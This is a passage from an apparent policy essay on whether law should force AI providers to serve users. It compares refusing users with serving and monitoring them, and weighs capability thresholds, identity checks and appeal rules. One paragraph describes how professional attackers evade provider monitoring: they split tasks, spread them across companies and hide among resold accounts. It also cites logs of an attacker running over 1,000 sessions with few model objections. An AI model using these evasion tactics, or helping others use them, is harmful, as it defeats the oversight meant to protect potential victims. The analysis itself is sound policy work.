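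Whether serving is safer than refusing depends on how much harm the provider can stop. Suppose each substitute's relative harm is measured against a first provider that serves everyone and stops nobody. In the example where refused users still do 48% of the harm, serving them is safer only if monitoring prevents more than 52%. With open-weight models at 0.95, monitoring has to prevent about 42%. For a group of professionals whose substitutes are 90% as harmful, it has to prevent only 10%.

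The case for monitoring is strongest for professional attackers, but they are also good at evading it. They can split tasks, spread them over several companies or hide among resold accounts. Even the inexpert attacker in the OALABS logs ran more than 1,000 sessions with few objections from the models. Monitoring has improved since then, but there is no good public estimate of how much harm it prevents.

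Monitoring one user can protect people from others, because the provider may learn a new method of attack, warn a victim or tip off another company, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. The formula doesn't count this, so it somewhat understates the benefit of serving. But most of the users a provider can monitor don't mind being monitored. A law guaranteeing access to Claude is unlikely to bring back someone who chose an open-weight model for privacy.

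The benefit of seeing what users do also depends on the provider's freedom to act on it. A company can already leave a suspicious account open while it investigates, then close it before the user does serious damage. Under a duty to serve that forbade bans based on suspicion, the company could keep watching but might not be able to intervene in time. It could report the user to the police, who may be slow or in another country. Providers therefore have a good reason to postpone some bans, but that reason does little to justify a law forbidding them.

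### Designs that would limit the danger

A legislature could limit a duty to serve by leaving providers free to refuse above a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that such thresholds are partly measurable but capture only one component of risk. Limits based on the computing power used in training are easier to apply, because a developer knows the figure long before the model causes any harm, but computing power is an unreliable guide to danger. A computing limit would also treat a large model's help with tax returns the same as its help with viruses.

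Setting the threshold for each task would be better. Anthropic has shown that this is possible by offering the same underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. The duty could cover any task that open-weight models already do about as well, except help towards mass-casualty weapons, which would always be exempt. Without that permanent exemption, the duty would expand whenever someone published a more dangerous model. Independent testers should decide what the duty covers, since a provider might exaggerate a danger to avoid serving a competitor.

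Identity checks could let providers serve more people without serving them anonymously. Suppose 1% of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and a check rejects 80% of them and 5% of the honest ones. The provider would serve 20 malicious customers instead of 100, but lose 495 honest ones. A check doesn't reveal a customer's intentions, and criminals can steal accounts that have passed it. Checks also exclude people who lack documents and people, such as dissidents, who have good reason to fear identifying themselves. Checks seem more justified for advanced hacking tools than for ordinary writing.

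A law could also let providers refuse only for stated reasons. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would make them publish their policies on denying service, which would help a customer challenge an arbitrary ban. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June 2026 letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts Fable 5's limits on hacking and bioweapons but objects to Anthropic's restrictions on using the model to build competing AI. A list of permitted reasons could allow the safety limits and forbid the commercial ones.

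Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, would also prefer that legislatures, not companies, decide which uses of AI are acceptable. They doubt that courts would enforce many of the companies' terms, and found that no developer had tried to enforce them with anything stronger than suspending accounts. If a duty to serve prevented providers from suspending accounts, they could not count on lawsuits to enforce their terms instead.

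The standard of proof would matter more than the list of reasons. If providers had to prove misuse before banning anyone, many dangerous users would keep their accounts. If providers could ban users on reasonable suspicion but had to explain the ban and hear appeals promptly, d might hardly fall. In the example with 1,000 banned accounts, appeals could restore many of the 500 honest users without first readmitting the 180 malicious users among the doubtful accounts. The explanation could name the rule the user broke without revealing how the provider detected the violation, and a regulator could see the full evidence.

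A threshold exempts the most dangerous capabilities from the duty to serve, but doesn't identify a fraudster who asks for something ordinary. An identity check makes it harder for that fraudster to return after a ban, and a requirement to give reasons protects honest customers mistaken for fraudsters. A duty with all three limits would mainly stop companies from cutting off competitors or banning customers without explanation, and would probably add little danger. A duty to accept every customer not yet proved to have broken the law would add much more danger, especially if it covered the restricted tiers.
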